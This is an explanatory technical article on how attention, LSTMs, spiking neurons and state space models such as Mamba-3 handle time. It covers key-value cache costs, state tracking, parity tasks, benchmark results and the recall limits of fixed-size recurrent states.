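# Recurrent and spiking neural networks as candidates for temporally extended machine cognition: where they stand

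## How attention, recurrence and spiking neurons handle time

Recurrent and spiking neural networks carry an internal state forward through time. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time, combining each new item with its state, a fixed-size set of numbers left over from the previous step. A spiking network works similarly, but its units are modeled on biological neurons. Each unit adds its input to a running total and sends a signal, called a spike, only when the total reaches a threshold. Recurrent networks were the leading method for translation and text generation until 2017, when a group at Google introduced the transformer. A transformer stores what it has read and searches it, rather than keeping a running summary. Most of today's large language models are transformers. They read and write text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word.

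Interest in the older designs has come back for two reasons. One is cost, because the transformer's store grows with every token. The other is a doubt about whether searching the past is a good way to keep track of the present. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue from that doubt. They work at Google DeepMind, and they use the phrase "temporally extended cognition" for what they think transformers do badly. Their model of it is a single equation:

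s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

The state now, s_t, depends on the state a moment ago and on the input x_t that has just arrived.

Handling time can cover three abilities, and a system may have one without the others. Retention means earlier input is still available later. State tracking means keeping a correct running account of something that changes with each input, such as the position of a ball under shuffled cups. Ongoing computation means the system keeps working or learning as time passes.

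Mozer and colleagues give an example in which retention succeeds and state tracking fails. They asked Gemini 3 (Fast), a Google language model, to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. The whole exchange was still in the model's input. In another run, a version that reasons in text before answering chose 42, wrote it down, and then answered "lower" when the guess was 42. These are single transcripts, and they grant that developers may have trained other models not to make this mistake. The transcripts show only that a model can have a complete record of an exchange and still give inconsistent answers.

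### Attention and the key-value cache

For every token, each layer of a transformer computes three lists of numbers, or vectors. The key works as a label for the token, the value holds the content to pass on, and the query is a cue for finding relevant content among the other tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, combine them like this:

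Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and d_k is the length of a key. For each token, the layer takes the dot product of the token's query with every key it may use, which gives one score per stored token. It divides the scores by √d_k because very large scores would leave almost no gradient for training. The softmax function then turns the scores z_1 … z_n into weights, exp(z_i) divided by the sum of all the exp(z_j). The weights are positive, add up to 1 and exaggerate differences between scores. For example, scores of 2 and 4 become weights of about 0.12 and 0.88. The output is the weighted average of the values. In a language model, a token may use only itself and the tokens before it.

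Nothing in the formula depends on word order, so Vaswani and colleagues add a code for each token's position to the input.

A language model writes one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as it goes. Software therefore computes them once and saves them. This store is the key-value cache, and Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size for one text:

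bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

An attention model usually caches two vectors, a key and a value, for every token in each of its key-value heads. Heads are copies of the attention operation that run side by side. Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each. Each vector holds 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number, so the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 gigabytes, and a million tokens need 328 gigabytes, which is more than the memory of four Nvidia H100 accelerators. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed vector instead of full keys and values and needs about a fifth as much memory per token, but its cache still doubles when the text doubles.

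The cache must be stored, and the processor must also read all of it again for each new token. According to Singh's analysis, memory traffic is the limit on long texts, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Systems usually serve many users at once so that they can share one reading of the model's parameters, but each user's text has its own cache. Singh's figures for Llama-3-70B put the parameters at 140 gigabytes. Cache traffic would overtake parameter traffic at roughly 430,000 tokens for a single user, and at about 53,000 tokens each for eight users served together.

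### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

The plain recurrent network replaces the store with one update rule:

h_t = f(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t and h_t is the state. W and U are weight matrices that training adjusts, and f is a squashing function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, that keeps the values within a fixed range. The state is the same size after ten steps as after ten million, so any information the network will need later has to fit into it.

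Training such a network requires the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would alter the error at the output. To compute it, software unrolls the network into a chain with one copy per step and passes the error signal back along the chain. Each step back multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of f. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) describes the consequences. If the product of the weight and the slope is usually below 1, the signal shrinks exponentially, and if it is above 1, the signal explodes. Over a hundred steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the signal to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. The slope of the logistic function, a common choice for f at the time, never exceeds 0.25, so along a simple chain any weight smaller than 4 makes the signal fade. A network whose error signals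 fade can learn that the last word matters, but it learns very slowly, or never, that a word a hundred steps back does.

Their remedy, the long short-term memory or LSTM, starts with a cell whose connection to itself has a weight of exactly 1 and no squashing function, so that an error signal travels back through it unchanged. Left unprotected, such a cell works poorly. The same incoming weight has to write useful input into the cell and keep irrelevant input out, and training pulls it both ways. So Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added gates, small units that output a number between 0 and 1 and multiply whatever passes through them. The input gate controls writing to the cell and the output gate controls reading from it. In 1997 those were the only two. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, credit the forget gate to Gers and co-workers in 2000 and give the form now in use:

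c_t = forget_t × c_{t−1} + in_t × z_t

h_t = out_t × ψ(c_t)

Here c_t is the cell's content, z_t is the candidate input, and ψ is another squashing function. The cell keeps its content indefinitely when the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, and new input overwrites it when these values are reversed. Since the gates depend on the current input and the previous output, the network can learn when to keep the content and when to overwrite it. On artificial test problems, the 1997 version learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

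### Why transformers displaced recurrent networks

LSTMs reduced the fading of the error signal, but they still have to finish step 499 before starting step 500. This makes poor use of graphics processors, which are fast because they do thousands of operations at once. A transformer can process all positions in a text together during training, because the whole text is known in advance. Vaswani and colleagues compared the number of operations that must happen one after another, which grows in proportion to sequence length in a recurrent layer and is constant in an attention layer. The path an error signal must travel scales the same way. From token 500 back to token 1, the signal passes through 499 updates in a recurrent layer and one in an attention layer.

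The results were good enough to settle the matter for translation. On a standard English–German test, where higher scores are better, the smaller of the two 2017 transformers scored 27.3 after twelve hours of training on eight processors. GNMT, Google's earlier recurrent system, had scored 24.6 with about seven times as much computation. On English–French, the smaller transformer trailed GNMT, 38.1 to 39.9, but the larger one beat it with 41.8.

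Attention and recurrence were closer in total work. For a sequence of n tokens and vectors of length d, attention takes on the order of n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d², so attention takes fewer when n is smaller than d. Vaswani and colleagues translated sentences, mostly a few dozen tokens long, with vectors of length 512, so n was well below d. At 128,000 tokens, n is much larger than d and recurrence takes fewer operations, which is a large part of why it is attractive again.

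Pöppel and colleagues, who include Hochreiter, list two weaknesses of the LSTM besides its speed. It struggles to replace a stored item when a better one turns up, and it has to compress everything into cells that hold a single number each, which hurts its predictions of rare words. Their redesign has two variants. One enlarges the cell to a matrix and drops the connections from one step's output to the next step's gates, so that training can run in parallel. The other keeps those connections, which they consider necessary for state tracking, and has to train step by step.

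### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The standard spiking unit is older than any of this and comes from models of nerve cells. Its state is one number, the membrane potential U, which behaves like the water level in a leaking bucket:

τ dU/dt = −(U − U_rest) + R I

The input current I, scaled by a resistance R, pushes the level up, and the leak pulls it back towards its resting value at a speed that the time constant τ sets. When U reaches the threshold, the neuron emits a spike and its potential drops. A digital computer runs this in steps:

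H_t = β V_{t−1} + x_t

S_t = 1 if H_t ≥ threshold, otherwise 0

V_t = H_t − threshold × S_t

The factor β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the potential that remains after the leak. H_t is the potential before any reset, S_t is the spike and V_t is the potential after the reset. *Parallel Training in Spiking Neural Networks* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies the input by 1 − β, which only rescales it, and compares two kinds of reset. Subtraction, as above, keeps whatever exceeded the threshold. A hard reset sets the potential to a constant, usually zero. Suppose a neuron with no leak and a threshold of 1 receives a single input of 4. With the hard reset it fires once, whatever the size of the input. With subtraction it fires at four consecutive steps, so the number of spikes preserves the input's size, but the last spike reflects an input that arrived three steps earlier.

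A network of such neurons is mathematically a recurrent network, even if no neuron connects back to itself or its neighbours, because each neuron's potential depends on its own previous value. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) show this in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* by rewriting a spiking network as a recurrent one.

Spikes make spiking networks hard to train. A neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is zero except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies slopes together, so a single zero makes the product zero and no weight upstream receives any correction. The gradient is therefore lost after one spike, whereas in the LSTM's predecessors it faded with distance. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient, which keeps the spike when the network runs and replaces it with a smooth curve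 only when computing the correction. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) points out that, even then, a weight changes only if there is spiking activity.

### The same three inputs through each mechanism

In this example, a linear recurrence (a recurrent network with no squashing function) and a spiking neuron receive the same input, 0.6, at each of three steps. Both have a decay of 0.9, so the linear recurrence follows h_t = 0.9 h_{t−1} + x_t. The spiking neuron also has a threshold of 1 and resets by subtraction.

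| Step | Linear recurrence holds | Spiking neuron reaches | Spike | Spiking neuron holds | Attention stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.626 | 0.726 | 0 | 0.726 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |

At the second step both recurrences reach 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.14. The linear one carries that value forward. The neuron fires, subtracts 1 and carries 0.14, so at the third step it reaches only 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.6 = 0.726. Over the three steps it sends 0, 1, 0 to the rest of the network. Attention has not summarised the inputs. Its output would be a weighted average of three equal numbers, which is 0.6 whatever the weights, and the number of inputs is recorded in the store and the position codes.

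Without a threshold, the neuron never spikes or resets, and its column becomes the same as the linear recurrence's. The reset accounts for the whole gap between the columns at step 3, since 1.626 − 0.726 = 0.9, which is the subtracted 1 after one step of leaking. Huang and colleagues make the general point by writing the reset-free potential as a weighted sum of past inputs, which here is 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.626. Simeone (2026), in *Modern Neuromorphic AI*, reaches the same identity by mapping the neuron without reset onto a state space model, a linear recurrence of the kind that Mamba-3 and other recent language models build on.

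Because a weighted sum needs no intermediate results, a processor can compute the third state without waiting for the second, or compute a hundred thousand states at once. The reset prevents this, because whether to subtract 1 at a given step depends on the potential at that step, which depends on whether the neuron fired at the previous step, and so on back to the beginning. Several designs therefore keep the spike as an output and remove the reset.

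Without the reset, a steady input of 0.6 drives the linear state towards 6. A neuron that fires whenever its state exceeds 1 would then fire at every step from the second onwards and pass very little information to the next layer. The reset holds the potential down and spaces out the spikes. Huang and colleagues look for other ways to get this control and propose a decay that varies with the input.

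Implementations also differ in when the subtraction takes effect. In the version of Neftci and colleagues, it takes effect one step later, after the leak, so the neuron in the example would hold 0.626 at step 3.

### Memory, work, training and recall

| | Softmax attention | LSTM | Linear recurrence | Spiking neuron with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory as the input grows | grows in proportion | fixed | fixed | fixed |
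| Work per new step | grows with the number of stored tokens | fixed | fixed | fixed for the neuron itself; further work only when it fires |
| Parallel training over the sequence | yes | no | yes | only with approximations |
| Exact recall of old input | yes, while it is in the cache | limited by the size of the state | limited by the size of the state | limited by the size of the state |

The last row shows the strictest limit. A linear recurrence that receives 0, 0 and then 1.626 ends in the same state as one that received 0.6 three times, and no later computation can tell the two histories apart. Real models have far larger states, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A state of 10,000 16-bit numbers holds 160,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes almost 16 bits to specify, so the state could reproduce a random string of at most about 10,000 tokens. *Repeat After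 Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for string copying: a two-layer transformer can copy exponentially long strings, while models with a fixed-size state are limited by its size. The paper also reports that pretrained transformers did far better than state space models at copying and at retrieving facts from their input. Ordinary text is much more compressible than a random string, so the limit matters most for things like serial numbers, code identifiers and exact quotations.

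Transformers and recurrent networks are less distinct than the table suggests. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) treats a transformer as a recurrent network whose state gains a row with every token. An engineer can cap the number of rows by discarding some, but the transformer then has the same problems as other models with a bounded state. Singh reports that performance on tasks that depend on arbitrary earlier positions drops abruptly when a system evicts too many old tokens.

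Attention has to store a growing set of keys and values because the softmax is computed over every past key for each new query. Without the softmax, the output for a query q is the sum of (q · k_i) v_i over all past tokens. Because q is the same in every term, the network can keep a running total of key-value products, a matrix of fixed size, and multiply it by each new query. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) develops this linear attention as a recurrent network. Simeone notes that without the softmax to magnify the best match, the weights on past tokens may come out nearly equal, making retrieval less precise.

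Transformers are at a disadvantage, at least in theory, in state tracking, which is a separate problem from recall. In state tracking, each state depends on the one before. A transformer passes information from one token to the next only as it moves up through the layers, so if s_5 is in layer 5, s_6 has to be in layer 6 or higher. Mozer and colleagues conclude that a long enough chain of updates needs more layers than the model has.

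Mozer and colleagues themselves report a good reply, which is that many updates can be combined in pairs. A thousand swaps of cups become 500 double swaps, then 250, and after about ten rounds one rearrangement is left, so the number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that this depth is enough for a broad class of such problems. Mozer and colleagues answer that proving suitable weights exist does not prove that training will find them. A model can also write out its intermediate state as text and read it back in through its first layer. They accept that this works but object to the computation required to do it for every small inference.

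Their own proposal has the same problem that led researchers to move away from the LSTM. They say a network must be trained sequentially if it is to track a state indefinitely under an arbitrary update rule. Linear recurrences can be trained in parallel because their update rule is restricted. It is still unclear how much state tracking a restricted rule allows, and much of the recent work on recurrent language models tries to find out.

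The spiking neuron's advantage is that it does less work per step. A spike is a 1 and silence is a 0, so a neuron that receives a spike adds a weight to its total without multiplying. Simeone notes that a multiplier typically uses several times the energy of an adder. In the worked example, the neuron spiked in one of three steps, so the neurons downstream could have skipped the other two. This saves energy only on hardware that skips the silent steps, as neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 are designed to do.

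### Recurrence over the sequence, over depth and in physical time

So far, recurrence has meant recurrence over the sequence, where the state advances one step per token. Writers also use the word for two other things.

Recurrence over depth means that a model passes one token, or a whole text, through the same layers several times before it answers. Universal Transformers, from 2018, are an early example, and a recent one is Huginn, a language model that repeats a block of its own layers. The repetition gives the model more computation per token but does not replace the key-value cache. Mozer and colleagues argue that it does not allow indefinite state tracking either, because all the tokens move through the repeated layers together and each state must still be computed at a greater depth than the one before. More loops let the model track more successive states, but the number remains limited.

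In a recurrent network that runs in physical time, the state depends on how much time has passed. Neftci and colleagues derive the decay factor from the membrane's time constant τ, as β = exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the length of one step. If a step lasts a millisecond, a decay factor of 0.9 corresponds to a τ of about 9.5 milliseconds, and the potential loses half its value in 6.6 milliseconds whether or not any input arrives. The neuron that held 0.726 would hold 0.529 after three milliseconds without input. The state of a recurrent language model changes only when a token arrives, so it stays the same if a user pauses for an hour between two words. For a robot or a hearing aid, the length of a silence can be important information, and it affects the state of a physical-time system without having to be encoded as input.

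Many spiking networks take a single input, such as an image, and spread it over several internal steps as a train of spikes, with brighter pixels producing more spikes. Simeone calls this virtual time. It is an inefficient way to represent numbers, since a code that only counts spikes can express just T + 1 different values in T steps. When a paper reports that a spiking network runs for eight time steps, those may be eight tokens, eight milliseconds or eight passes over the same image, and only the first two involve handling time.

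Physical-time systems also come closest to ongoing computation in its stronger sense, learning while they run. Backpropagation through time is poorly suited to this because it requires saving every neuron's activity at every step and then going back over it. Spiking network researchers have instead developed local learning rules. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity adjusts the connection between two neurons according to the relative timing of their spikes, but Simeone considers it insufficient on its own for learning towards a goal. Adding a reward or error signal sent to the whole network gives three-factor rules, which can let a network learn from outcomes without replaying the past. Most work on these rules so far has used standard spiking networks, not language models.

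## Mamba-3: a language model with fixed-size memory and no attention

Linear recurrences restrict the update rule so that training can run in parallel. The Mamba family of state space models is the best-known attempt to test how much a language model can do under that restriction. The latest member, Mamba-3, came out in March 2026 from researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Together AI and Cartesia AI. In its basic form it has no attention layers and no key-value cache. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares trained versions with up to 1.5 billion parameters to transformers of the same size.

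### One recurrence, two ways of computing it

The core of a Mamba layer is a pair of equations:

h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + γ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

Here x_t is the input for token t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. The vector B_t sets where in the state the input goes, and C_t sets what the layer reads out. The decay α_t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old state that the layer keeps, and γ_t scales the new input. The layer computes B_t, C_t, α_t and γ_t from the current token alone, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on the network's previous output.

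When the model is writing text, it uses the equations as they stand. It updates the state once per token and then has no further need of the token. During training, the whole text is available, so every decay is known before any state is. If w_t stands for γ_t B_t x_t, the third state is

h_3 = α_3 α_2 w_1 + α_3 w_2 + w_3

Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in the spiking neuron without its reset, so a graphics processor can compute every position at once. The weight on input i in output t is γ_i × (C_t · B_i) × the product of the decays in between. The processor can fill in the whole table of these weights with matrix multiplications. The sum looks like attention without the softmax, with C as the query, B as the key, x as the value and an extra factor that shrinks with distance.

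A full table grows with the square of the text's length. Software therefore cuts the text into chunks, uses the table inside each chunk and passes the state from one chunk to the next, which keeps the total work proportional to the length. Both methods produce the same outputs, apart from rounding.

What makes Mamba "selective" is how it sets α_t and γ_t. For each token the layer computes a step size Δ_t, and then

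α_t = exp(Δ_t A) and γ_t = Δ_t

where A is a negative number. Suppose A is −1. A step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the state and gives the new token a weight of 0.1. A step size of 3 keeps 5% of the state and gives the new token a weight of 3. A layer can therefore learn to pass over one token almost without trace and to let another wipe the state nearly clean.

The line starts with S4, which Albert Gu and two colleagues introduced in 2021. S4 applied the same update at every step regardless of the input, and its complex-valued transition matrix mixed the entries of the state. Models of that generation did well on images and audio but lagged behind transformers on language. In 2023, Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, which made the update depend on the input and reduced the matrix to a separate real decay for each entry. Mamba-2, in 2024, used a single decay for each head, which sped up training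 because it suited the matrix-multiplication hardware on graphics processors. Language-modelling scores held up through these simplifications, but Mamba-2's transition could only shrink the old state, at a single rate within each head.

### Blending neighbouring inputs

State space models begin as equations in continuous time, and text arrives in separate tokens, so a designer has to approximate what happens between one token and the next. Mamba-2 in effect holds the input constant at its newest value. The first change in Mamba-3, exponential-trapezoidal discretization, blends the newest input with the one before:

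h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t B_{t−1} x_{t−1} + λ_t Δ_t B_t x_t

The layer computes λ_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. Setting it to 1 gives back Mamba-2.

The textbook reason for such a blend is that, when λ_t stays close to ½, the error in approximating the input's contribution shrinks with the cube of the step size instead of the square. Lahoti and colleagues trained 440-million-parameter versions and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The learned blend scored 15.72, a fixed ½ scored 15.76 and no blend scored 15.81. The model did best when nothing held λ_t near ½, so numerical accuracy is probably not what helps. The extra term also works as a small filter over neighbouring tokens, which may be the more useful way to see it.

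The gain is small in any case. A simpler change, adding learned constants to B and C, helped much more, and removing them raised perplexity to 16.49. With both the constants and the blend, Mamba-3 could drop the short convolution that most recent recurrent language models place before their recurrence. Putting the convolution back made the score slightly worse.

### Rotation and the parity of a bit string

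The second change restores complex numbers, and the parity problem shows why. In this problem, a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and must determine whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. This takes only one bit of memory, but that bit has to flip at every 1 and stay the same at every 0.

Take a state that starts at +1, and a rule that multiplies it by −1 when the input is 1 and by +1 when the input is 0. Compare it with a recurrence that has a decay of 0.5 and adds each bit to its state:

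| Bit | Ones so far | State that flips sign | State that decays and adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (odd) | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 (odd) | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 (even) | +1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 3 (odd) | −1 | 1.625 |
| 0 | 3 (odd) | −1 | 0.8125 |

The sign of the flipping state gives the answer at every step, for a string of any length. In the last column, the one even case, 1.25, lies between two odd cases, 1 and 1.625, so no single cut-off separates odd from even. In longer strings, the odd and even cases interleave more finely. A decay of 1 doesn't help much, because the state is then a count of the 1s, and the layers above would have to learn a function that alternates each time the count goes up by one. They might learn it up to the lengths seen in training, but nothing ensures that the pattern holds for longer strings.

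Mamba-3 gets the flip from rotation. It treats the state as pairs of numbers, each pair a point on a plane. Every token shrinks the point towards the centre and turns it by an angle θ_t that the layer computes from that token. A turn of 180° is the same as multiplying by −1. A negative decay would work just as well for parity, and Riccardo Grazzi and co-workers had already shown that allowing one lets older linear recurrences learn the task. Rotation can also count in threes, which a sign cannot do, because three turns of 120° bring the point back to its starting angle.

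Training can still run in parallel with rotation because angles add up. A turn of 30° followed by a turn of 50° is a turn of 80°. The software keeps a running total of the angles and applies it to B when writing and to C when reading, so the recurrence between them stays as simple as in Mamba-2. Transformers use much the same method, called rotary position embedding, to mark word order, but their angles follow a fixed schedule, while Mamba-3's depend on the text.

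To test this, Lahoti and colleagues trained small networks of one to three layers on strings of up to 160 symbols and evaluated them on strings of 256. In the arithmetic tasks, the network must compute a sum modulo a small number. Scores are scaled so that guessing gets about 0 and perfect answers get 100. Gated DeltaNet is a competing linear recurrence, used here in a version that allows negative values.

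| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Mamba-3 with a fixed schedule of angles | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

Gated DeltaNet matched or beat Mamba-3 on all three tasks, so rotation is not the only way to get this ability. Mamba-2 scored 47.8 on arithmetic without brackets, well above chance, although Lahoti and colleagues write that it does no better than chance.

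A second group, Liang and Song (2026), has since repeated the comparison in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*. They describe the rotating state as a damped spring that swings past its resting point. They built versions of the model whose springs return without swinging past it, keeping everything else the same. The rotating version scored 100 on parity and 95.3 on counting modulo 3, while the others scored below 5 on both. The gap was narrower on arithmetic without brackets, where the rotating version scored 95.7 and the version with the slowest-returning spring scored 81.6. So the rotation itself seems to be responsible for the high scores on parity and counting, while a state that doesn't rotate can reach most of the same score on that arithmetic task.

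Rotations take little compute because their angles simply add, but angles give the same total in any order, so the state's own transition cannot register which of two turns came first. Tracking a ball under shuffled cups requires knowing the order, since swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third leaves the ball somewhere different from the same swaps in reverse. In *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, Fujii and Yamakita (2026) trained models on up to 64 swaps among five items and had them predict the final arrangement out of 120 possibilities. A single Mamba-3 block got 0.8% right, which is chance. Four blocks got 53% at 64 swaps and 2% at 128. Fujii and Yamakita then added a term that reflects the state along a direction the input selects, because the result of reflections along different directions depends on their order.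 With this term, one block got 100% at 64 swaps and 99.6% at 128, though accuracy fell on longer sequences. A standard Mamba-3 can therefore keep a running count but is poor at tracking rearrangements.

### More arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic

The third change is about hardware. To generate each token, the processor fetches the state from memory, updates it and writes it back. Fetching takes most of the time. Mamba-2 does about 2.5 arithmetic operations for each byte it moves, while an Nvidia H100 processor can do about 295 in the time it takes to move a byte, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

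In a Mamba-2 head, the state is an N by P matrix, 128 by 64 in the models here, and each token adds one product of two vectors to it. The multi-input, multi-output form of Mamba-3 adds R such products at once and reads out R results, with R = 4. The state stays the same size, so memory traffic hardly grows, but the layer does about four times as much arithmetic on it. By the paper's formula, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic rises from about 2.4 operations per byte to about 7.3 at these sizes. Most of the processor is still idle, but the extra arithmetic adds little time. On an H100, one update took 0.179 milliseconds with the new form, compared with 0.156 without it and 0.203 for Mamba-2.

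This slows training, in theory by up to a factor of R. Lahoti and colleagues measured about a twofold slowdown for the layer code they released. To keep the comparison fair, they removed parameters from other parts of the model so that the total stayed the same.

### Language modelling and speed

For the main comparison, Lahoti and colleagues trained every architecture on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, 2,048 tokens at a time, at four sizes from 180 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The table below shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The first two columns give perplexity on held-out text and average accuracy on seven standard tests of language and common-sense knowledge. The last two give accuracy at extracting a stated fact from a document in the model's input, using web pages for SWDE and regulatory documents for FDA.

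| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy (%) | SWDE (%) | FDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Mamba-3, single input | 10.35 | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 |
| Mamba-3, multi-input | 10.24 | 57.6 | 36.3 | 29.3 |

Mamba-3 scores slightly higher than the transformer on general language tests. The multi-input version leads by 0.7 points at 180 million parameters, 1.4 at 440 million, 2.5 at 880 million and 2.2 at 1.5 billion. These are small margins between small models, and Mamba-3's designers also trained the models it was compared with. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a language model needs attention to predict ordinary text well. The transformer is far ahead in the last two columns, and the single-input Mamba-3 gets less than half the transformer's score on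 FDA.

Rotation seems to matter for ordinary text as well as for puzzles. When Liang and Song switched it off in some layers of trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, recall of facts learned in training barely changed, but accuracy dropped sharply on a test where the last word of a passage depends on the whole passage. They also trained models from scratch with and without rotation. At 444 million parameters, the model with rotation scored 13.2 on a set of long-document tasks and the one without it scored 10.6, but at 187 million there was no gain (9.5 with rotation, 9.8 without). All of these scores are low, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of usefulness.

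To compare speed, Lahoti and colleagues timed the models on one H100 processing 128 texts at once. Each model read an input and then wrote the same number of tokens. The transformer was Llama-3.2-1B, a somewhat smaller Meta model, running on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

| Tokens read, then written | Llama-3.2-1B (seconds) | Mamba-3, single input (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
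| 512 | 4.45 | 4.39 |
| 4,096 | 58.6 | 35.1 |
| 16,384 | 976.5 (estimated) | 140.6 |

Mamba-3 is no faster than the transformer at 512 tokens and 1.7 times as fast at 4,096. The factor of seven at 16,384 tokens is an estimate. The transformer's cache for 128 texts did not fit in the processor's memory, so Lahoti and colleagues timed 16 texts and multiplied by eight. This is reasonable for a single H100, which would have to process the texts in batches anyway. Mamba-3's advantage is in writing long outputs, while the transformer was faster at reading alone, taking 2.1 seconds for 4,096 tokens against Mamba-3's 4.0.

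### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

The poor scores on SWDE and FDA reflect a memory limit that no training method can entirely remove. A state of S bits can take at most 2^S values, while there are 2^n different strings of n random bits. Two strings that leave the network in the same state produce the same output, so the network can reproduce at most 2^S strings correctly, a fraction 2^(S−n) of the total. If the strings are one bit longer than the state, the network fails on at least half of them, and if they are ten bits longer, it fails on more than 99.9%. The argument holds for any update rule and any number of parameters, because Jelassi and colleagues limit only the memory that depends on the input.

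Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) prove in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that a recurrent network's memory must grow in proportion to the length of a list even when the network only has to fetch one item, rather than copy the whole list. Suppose one computer runs the network over a list of n random bits and sends only the final state to a second computer. Starting from that same state each time, the second computer can have the network report the bit at every position in turn. If all the answers are correct, the state must contain the whole list. Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, does not reduce the memory needed, because everything the network writes after reading the list also comes from that state.

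Both results are about what is possible in principle, and real models have large states. By its published settings, the 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 has 24 layers with 524,288 state numbers each, or about 25 megabytes at 2 bytes per number. A transformer of the same width and depth that kept full keys and values would fill that much memory after 128 tokens. But 25 megabytes, or about 200 million bits, could in principle store more than ten million random tokens, and the SWDE and FDA tests use inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. The counting argument therefore cannot fully explain those scores. Part of the explanation must be that training does not teach the network to use its state as an exact store.

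Experiments by Jelassi and colleagues fit this. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. When the models had trained only on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. They also gave models already trained on ordinary text a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer of 410 million parameters beat a Mamba of 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were, if anything, slightly better at predicting text.

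The order of the input mattered a great deal. In one variant, the models had to find a short sequence in a long string and report what followed it. Mamba handled strings beyond its training length perfectly when the sequence came first, because it could store the sequence and ignore everything else, but it did badly when the sequence came after the string. So a recurrent model can find something in a long text if the target comes before the text, which is not the case when a user pastes in a contract and then asks about clause 14.

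Wen and colleagues ran a similar check with questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They used a transformer of 1.3 billion parameters and a Mamba model trained to imitate it, and kept only 350 questions that all the models answered correctly when given just the two relevant paragraphs. When the researchers mixed in up to six irrelevant paragraphs, Mamba's accuracy dropped the most. When the relevant paragraphs always came right before the question, all the models' accuracy stayed steady, so the extra length alone did no harm.

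They also prove that the gap closes if the network can search its own input or has a single attention layer on top. With either addition, a recurrent network using chain of thought can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time. The proof does not establish whether training would find the solution.

### Adding attention back

Mamba-3 improved on Mamba-2 in one retrieval test, which hides a sentence in 4,096 tokens of filler text, twice the length used in training. Mamba-3's single-input version found the sentence 88% of the time and Mamba-2 found it 62% of the time. The transformer scored 0, possibly because of how it encodes positions. The single-input version was no better than Mamba-2 on SWDE and FDA, as shown in the table above.

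Lahoti and colleagues therefore expect recurrent layers to appear mostly in hybrid models, which interleave them with attention. They trained a hybrid with 1.5 billion parameters and one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers. Adding attention raised the scores on two lookup tests, from 28.5 to 58.5 on SWDE and from 23.4 to 65.9 on FDA, both above the pure transformer's. The average on the general language tests stayed at 56.4.

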